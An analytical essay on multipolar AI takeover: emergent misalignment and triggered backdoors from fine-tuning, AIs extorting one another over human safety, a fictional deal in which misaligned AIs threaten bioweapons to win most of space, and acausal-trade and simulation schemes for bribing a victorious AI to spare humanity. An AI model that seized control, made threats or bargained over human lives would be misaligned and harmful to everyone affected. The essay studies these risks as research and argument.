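The extra training doesn't seem to turn a model evil in every situation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers were most malicious when the questions resembled its training data. Rewriting the bad advice as computer code, or the code as advice, cut the effect by about half.

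In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that only about 40 examples of good advice seemed to undo the effects of training a model on risky financial advice. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and much of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched their lengths. An attitude that depends so much on the form of the training data may not be a stable aim.

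These experiments show that a small amount of training can make a model express hostility that nobody intended, but not that any model has a lasting aim to harm people and would pursue it if it had power. Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as "non-goal-directed" and warn that their tests may not predict practical harm.

The results still matter for counting value systems. Many companies fine-tune models for narrow tasks, so one developer's model could have many variants, and a few might become hostile by accident. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a request contained a particular trigger. Ordinary tests could miss a hostile variant like that.

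Several systems could also become hostile for the same reason. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs made the models noticeably more misaligned, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs reduced their misalignment scores from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, which includes many stories about AIs that turn on humanity. If such stories made systems hostile, they would probably affect several at once. That would make a lone hostile system less likely than the table suggests, and a hostile majority, which nobody could contain, more likely.

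### Why caring invites threats

If no AI cared about people, no AI could gain anything by threatening them. Once one does care, others can demand resources from it in exchange for people's safety. An extortioner could be completely indifferent to people rather than hostile, and hurt them only because someone else cares about them.

Extortion differs from ordinary bargaining because an extortioner would have no reason to hurt anyone if the caring system didn't exist, whereas the indifferent majority would use Earth anyway.

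In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer. If he gives in, she spends the resources on things he doesn't value. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

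Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that threats could cancel the gains from trade even if parties seldom carried them out. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things, and some bad things may also take fewer resources to produce. Suppose a galaxy used for harm does 100 times as much harm as a well-used galaxy does good. If extortionists used 1 percent of all galaxies to carry out threats, they would more than cancel the good that everyone else did with the other 99 percent.

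Caring systems could lose heavily even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that those with the best values may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to those with fewer scruples. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of their essay, MacAskill warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could turn out "worse than nothing."

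Extortion probably threatens people's welfare more than their survival. Hostages are useful only while someone can still save them, so an extortioner has a reason to keep people alive. But it also has a reason to make their prospects as frightening as possible, and Greenblatt thinks that using people for threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. A caring system could use brain scans to revive people, but an extortioner with copies of the scans could threaten to run the same people in terrible conditions.

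Having many AI systems creates a danger of extortion that a system ruling Earth alone would avoid, since there would be no other AI on the planet to threaten it. The danger also grows faster than the number of systems. If two of ten systems care about people, there are 16 pairs in which one that doesn't care could threaten one that does. If four of twenty care, there are 64 such pairs.

### Refusing to pay and banning threats

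A caring system could make threats pointless by never giving in to them. Carrying out a threat takes effort, so a system that is certain of getting nothing has no reason to make one. But this works only if others are almost sure that the caring system will refuse. Suppose an extortioner demands 100 galaxies and would use up one galaxy in carrying out the threat. If it carries out every threat that fails, so that others believe the next one, it gains on average whenever its victim has more than about a 1 percent chance of giving in.

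AI systems that can read each other's code might be able to prove that they never give in to extortion. An extortioner could still commit to its threat first, hoping that its victim would then give in. A system that cares about humans would have to either let people suffer or abandon its policy, and the more it cared, the harder it would be to refuse. A policy of refusal also doesn't deter a hostile system that wants to carry out its threat anyway.

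Refusing every demand would also be a mistake. If the indifferent majority asked for a few galaxies in exchange for sparing Earth, a system that treated this as extortion and refused on principle would let everyone die.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite Tobias Baumann's 2018 proposal to use "surrogate goals" to deflect threats. A system that cares about people would adopt an extra goal, such as preventing some harmless event, and mind failing at it as much as it minds harm to people. Extortioners could then threaten to cause that event instead of hurting people, and no one would suffer if they carried out the threat. This works only if the system sincerely cares about preventing the harmless event and extortioners believe that it does.

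AI systems could instead agree to punish anyone who makes threats. Most of them will care about something that others could damage, so a ban on threats would protect them too. A system that wants little beyond resources it can guard would gain less from a ban, and might prefer to keep threatening the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They still recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that takes a lot of resources.

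The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a threat. A caring system might want the ban to cover any plan to use Earth without its consent. The indifferent majority could reply that such a ban would take Earth away from them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth. Researchers publish little on the subject because learning about it can sometimes make threats more likely. There may be better remedies that nobody has described in public.

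### A fictional settlement

The scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, includes a deal in which an AI that cares about people gives up a lot to avoid a war. By December 2027, three AI systems matter in the story. Elara-3 is aligned and works with the US government. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are misaligned allies that have gained control of weapons in many countries and prepared biological weapons. A few weeks earlier, they estimated that they had only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, and they expect Elara-3 to outgrow them.

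American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats and press ahead. Elara-3 persuades them not to, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't fear retaliation as human leaders do. The two AIs will become irrelevant if they wait, but could eventually control whole galaxies if they fight and win.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 directly. They care little about Earth and offer to leave it alone in return for a share of everything else. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 percent of space, Agent-4 will get 25 percent, and Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

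In Goldstein's model of war, a party with a 10 percent chance of winning could insist on about a tenth of what is at stake. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three-quarters. They can demand so much because a war would kill people, which Elara-3 badly wants to avoid. Elara-3 also shares humans' dislike of risk, so it prefers a small share of the universe to a gamble in which it could lose everything.

The deal is partly ordinary bargaining, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 want space for themselves and would fight for it if they had to. But it also resembles extortion, in that they get more than their strength warrants because the other side cares about the people who would die.

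To enforce the agreement, the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, which will run on most of the world's AI chips. Making enough suitable chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the US uses mass surveillance to make sure Agent-4 isn't adding to its biological weapons. The treaty could collapse at any time.

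If humanity survived and settled other galaxies but permanently lost three-quarters of space, people who mainly want to live would probably consider this an excellent outcome, while those who mainly want humans to govern the future would consider it a great loss.

The AI Futures Project argues that a closer race between more developers would produce a greater variety of powerful AIs, making it more likely that some are aligned and that some are misaligned. It considers the overall effect uncertain, because aligned AIs might neutralize the misaligned ones or lose to them. An aligned AI that tries to prove it is aligned is telling the truth, and it can expect humans to support it once they recognize this. In the story, that support gives Elara-3 the computing power to catch up. A misaligned AI can use whichever attacks are hardest to stop and act without permission, while an aligned AI may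 have to consult people and respect laws and norms.

If humans had already lost control, their support would be worth much less. But a protector might be a misaligned system that happened to care about people. Such a system might not have learned to ask humans for permission, in which case it could act as quickly as its enemies.

The scenario is a story, so its deal's success is not evidence that a real deal would succeed. Its lead author also thought the deal could plausibly collapse into world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and suggested that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything.

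### Protectors that disagree

AI systems that care about humans could still disagree about what is good for them. One might aim to make people as happy as possible, and another to give them whatever they prefer. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people with these two views agree about simple improvements such as better health, but would disagree as technology let them pursue each aim further. The happiest possible life might be unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences left, which someone who valued preferences could think worse than an ordinary life. Two such systems would probably cooperate while people were in danger of dying, and come into conflict later over how people should live.

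Their disagreement could protect people from either system's mistakes. Suppose each of three protectors has an independent 20 percent chance of favoring some disastrous change to human life. The chance of disaster would be 20 percent if one of them ruled alone, but less than 1 percent if every change needed the consent of all three. But the same rule would block many improvements. If each protector had an 80 percent chance of recognizing a good change, all three would approve it only about half the time.

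Giving each protector a veto is safe only if people can carry on as they are when the protectors fail to agree. For example, if people needed shelters before someone else's factories ruined the climate, they could die because the protectors argued for too long about the shelters' design.

Protectors could avoid some quarrels by combining their aims. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members have both. Protectors could also run separate communities and let people choose between them. If people were free to leave, each protector would have a reason to treat them in ways they liked.

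The worst conflicts would arise if one system considered an act kind and another considered it murder. For example, a system that uploaded everyone for their own safety would seem hostile to one that believed uploading kills people. The second system might go to war to stop the first, or give it resources for each person it did not upload. The first could then gain by threatening to upload more people than it otherwise would have.

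Humans would probably gain from having several protectors if the protectors first agreed to keep everyone alive and to let each person refuse changes to themselves. Under that agreement, each protector could still try to persuade people that its own idea of a good life was best.

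## Protectors outside Earth: aliens, other branches and simulators

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a reader asked why aliens should be more likely than the AI itself to keep humans in a zoo. The reader then suggested that there may be a great many aliens, so some might care about humans even if the average one doesn't. This applies the argument from many value systems to aliens across the whole universe.

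Distant protectors could not defend Earth themselves, so they would have to reward an AI here for sparing people. An indifferent AI that expected such a reward would act much like a caring one. Greenblatt's argument that AIs would have a small motive to spare people relies mostly on rewards of this kind.

### Selling humans to aliens

An AI that expands through space may eventually meet aliens who would trade for humans. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to such aliens. The AI would need only enough foresight to keep something it might sell, not an unusual theory of rational choice.

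An AI that planned to sell scans of humans to aliens would have to wait a long time for a buyer. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, because if they were more common they would already have taken Earth. Even if both sides expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for tens of millions of years. An AI interested only in the sale could therefore kill everyone now and store the scans, unless it expected buyers to pay more for a living population.

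The buyers might also want humans for their own reasons. Soares thinks this makes the future more likely to be weird than nice. A scan can be copied, so an AI could sell the same people to both a kind buyer and a cruel one. A skeptical reader of the notes for Redwood Research gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that dealings with aliens, with or without contact, would lead an AI to care about humans. That reader thought enough aliens would have to be kind in a very particular way, regretting the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it.

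### Deals without contact

Two parties can trade without exchanging a message if each can predict what the other will do. Suppose an AI on Earth wants paperclips, and a distant civilization wants young species to survive. The civilization works out how AIs in this position behave, and makes paperclips for them only if it predicts that they spare their creators. The AI works out that the civilization has this policy and spares humans, because the universe as a whole will contain more paperclips if it does. Neither party's action causes the other's, so this is called *acausal trade*.

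The trade works only if the civilization's decision to make paperclips depends on its prediction of what the AI will do. If the civilization would make them anyway, the AI does best to take Earth as well. The AI also has to care about paperclips it will never see.

A related idea, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, relies on similar reasoners making similar choices. Someone who plays the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of themselves can expect the copy to choose as they do, which is a reason to cooperate. In a large enough universe, an AI might have many distant counterparts that reason as it does but have different aims. If it gives a little weight to what others value, that is evidence that its counterparts give some weight to what it values. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilization. Soares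 answered that the idea had seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he looked at it closely. An AI that considers only what its own actions cause would have no reason to cooperate on this basis.

### Rewarding mercy in a simulation

Matolcsi proposes a more concrete arrangement, which he regards as basically acausal trade in another form. Rolf Nelson posted an earlier version on a message board in 2007, and the book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses the idea as "anthropic capture."

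Suppose humans somewhere build an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe. They use a little of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI, accurately enough that an AI which has only just taken over can't tell the simulation from reality. The simulators reveal themselves and give the AI ten real planets if it stops anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves people alone, and alters itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it harms people or investigates first, the simulators stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

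An AI that takes over the real Earth can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, sparing Earth loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated. Sparing Earth is therefore worthwhile if it thinks the chance that it's in a simulation is more than one in eleven. It may later conquer the galaxy and conclude that its world is real, but by then it will have made itself unable to harm people.

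Matolcsi would give the AI all ten planets only if it left people alone, and would deduct something for each person it killed. He would give it two if it left only some people alive and free, or if it destroyed everyone's bodies but ran their minds as uploads. He asks for survival and freedom instead of an ideal future, so the AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human values. It would only have to predict what the simulators would approve of, much as it learned in training to predict what people would reward.

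He published the proposal partly so that future AIs would read it and conclude that some humans really would pay. *Message to Any Future AI* also tries to persuade any AI that reads it, even one whose only goal is to make paperclips, that preserving humans is in its interest.

An AI that delayed its expansion to spare humans could lose galaxies, and ten planets would not make up for them. Matolcsi thinks that if aliens were also claiming territory, an AI that waited a year could lose up to a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe. If an AI cared about this loss, he would offer it considerably more than it stood to lose.

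### Who could afford to pay

Soares doubts that the humans who succeed would have enough to offer. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and humans might survive in only some of them. A 20 percent chance of survival doesn't imply that humans survive in a fifth of the branches, because the estimate may reflect uncertainty about how hard alignment is. If it is too hard, humans could fail in nearly all of them. If survival took 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, humans would survive in only about one branch in 40 sextillion. Soares calculates that the humans in those branches could hardly buy the others a single star with everything they owned.

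Suppose an AI loses a billionth of its resources by sparing Earth, and survivors have to cover that loss in every branch where humans failed.

| Branches in which humans succeed | Share of their resources the survivors must pay |
|---|---|
| One in two | a billionth |
| One in five | four billionths |
| One in a million | a thousandth |
| One in a billion | everything |
| One in ten billion | ten times what they have |

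Greenblatt used Soares's career to argue that surviving branches can't be as rare as one in 40 sextillion. Suppose Soares's work makes an AI takeover less likely by only one part in ten billion. Whether he was conceived depended on a small quantum event a few decades ago. If one such event can change humanity's prospects by that much, 75 such events should be able to change those prospects far more than Soares's figure implies. But Greenblatt admitted that trade would still be difficult if only one branch in ten billion survived.

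Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they could begin fifty years ago, since they could change who was born. He was much less sure they would be enough if they began now. Branches that split off recently contain the same people, who would badly want to rescue their other selves. But if humanity is doomed here, it is probably doomed in nearly all of those branches too. Humanity may survive more often in branches that split off long ago, but the people there would be strangers to us and would have a vast number of other lost worlds to rescue.

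The resources for a rescue need not come from humans. Several people in the discussion of Matolcsi's post compared the arrangement to insurance. Young species that don't yet know whether they will succeed could all adopt a policy of rescuing those that fail if they themselves succeed. Greenblatt guesses that evolved life may control about half of all resources, and thinks that even a thousandth would probably be enough to prevent the worst slaughter. For example, if evolved life controlled a thousandth of all resources and devoted a ten-thousandth of that to rescues, rescues would receive a ten-millionth of all resources, or a hundred times the billionth in the table.

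Soares thought the premiums would be high because the members of the pool would tend to fail together. If alignment is too hard for species like ours, all such species fail and none can help the others. A much more competent species could still help, but out of charity, since it never needed the insurance. Soares compared humans who took credit for such a rescue to a child who watches a firefighter save someone and says they would have done the same if they were big and strong.

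Soares also argued that the payers would struggle to tell real lost worlds from merely plausible ones, so their payments would be spread far too thinly. He withdrew this objection while settling the terms of a bet about it with Matolcsi. Simulators could, for instance, hide near a real alien species that was about to launch a misaligned AI, and test that AI. Soares replied that they could just as well reveal themselves and buy the species from the AI. He therefore still sees the scheme as a complicated form of selling humans to aliens, but he conceded that a non-negligible share of aliens might buy because of an agreement rather than on a whim.

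### Who would want to pay

Those able to save humans may have better uses for the resources. Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, so survivors would do better to enjoy their planets than to trade them for people elsewhere. Matolcsi accepts that the deal is bad for anyone who wants the greatest total happiness, since it gives up several planets to save one. But many people would gladly make that sacrifice to keep their friends and their friends' children alive, and they could use their own share of the resources without everyone else's agreement.

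Greenblatt makes the same point in the notes for Redwood Research. Nearly all powerful beings, including humans in other branches, might prefer to do something else with their resources, but a tiny fraction of them could be enough to protect humans if each spent a substantial share of what it had. The skeptical reader of those notes gave a 1 percent chance that humans in other branches would offer enough to make an AI care, because they would be too sparse to have much to bargain with.

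People who now intend to keep such a promise may feel differently once they are safe. One commenter on Matolcsi's post compared his promise to a child's vow to spend all their future wealth on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would honor a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on action figures. The commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that people who had met their practical needs might have an equally good use for every planet.

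Outsiders who could reward an AI for sparing people might instead recreate those people in their own part of the universe, because that would take fewer resources. This would satisfy someone who thinks a faithful copy is the same person, but it would not stop the AI here from killing everyone.

A misaligned AI that had taken over its own branch could bid against the human simulators by running simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi expects humans to win most such contests because the rewards would take more resources than the simulations. Some humans would give many planets for Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to offer extra for it.

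### Whether an AI would take the offer

An AI might dismiss the idea. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a real planet for simulators it has never seen. He doubts that an AI with this attitude could manage a complicated takeover, but notes that some politically shrewd people would never take an argument about simulations seriously. The AI could also think of so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that it stopped trying to please any of them.

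Soares argues that a more sophisticated AI that cares about the universe as a whole will compare what it gives up with the total it can expect in return. Running a million simulations instead of one adds nothing if the total it is offered stays the same. If such an AI cares only about its own experiences, he thinks it would see the simulations as a threat and ignore them. Matolcsi replies that he is offering AIs something better than they would otherwise have, and that those that refuse would not be tortured. He would still run many simulations, in case the first AI to take over reasons less carefully than his critics expect.

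Outside offers would be least effective during the takeover. Greenblatt points out that an AI might not yet be good at predicting distant civilizations, and that those civilizations would know this, so neither side could make its choice depend on the other's. Matolcsi concedes that an AI would use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of winning, because the universe is worth far more to it than the planets he would deduct. His proposal mainly protects people from what an AI does after it has won.

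### What outside offers would change

If outsiders offer AIs enough in return for protecting humans, humans no longer need any AI on Earth to care about them for their own sake. Building more systems with different values also doesn't make such offers more likely, because they are all in the same universe.

The systems could still differ in how they respond. A system that wanted only to transform Earth would have no use for planets elsewhere, and one that ignored deals made without contact would not be influenced by them. Greenblatt's estimate of a 75 percent chance that trade would be enough assumes that AIs care about this kind of trade. If that figure is right and each system has, for illustration, an independent 40 percent chance of caring, the chance that adequate offers exist and at least one system responds is 30 percent with one system, 59 percent with three and 69 percent with five.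 Adding more systems cannot raise it above 75 percent.

Matolcsi's scheme is for an AI that has already won and can keep its rivals from destroying Earth. In a multipolar outcome, a system that hoped for the reward would have to protect people from the other AIs or offer those AIs something in return for their cooperation. It could promise them part of the reward, but those that didn't believe anyone far away would provide it would want galaxies they could reach. Like a system that cared about people for their own sake, it would need enough power of its own to make that trade.
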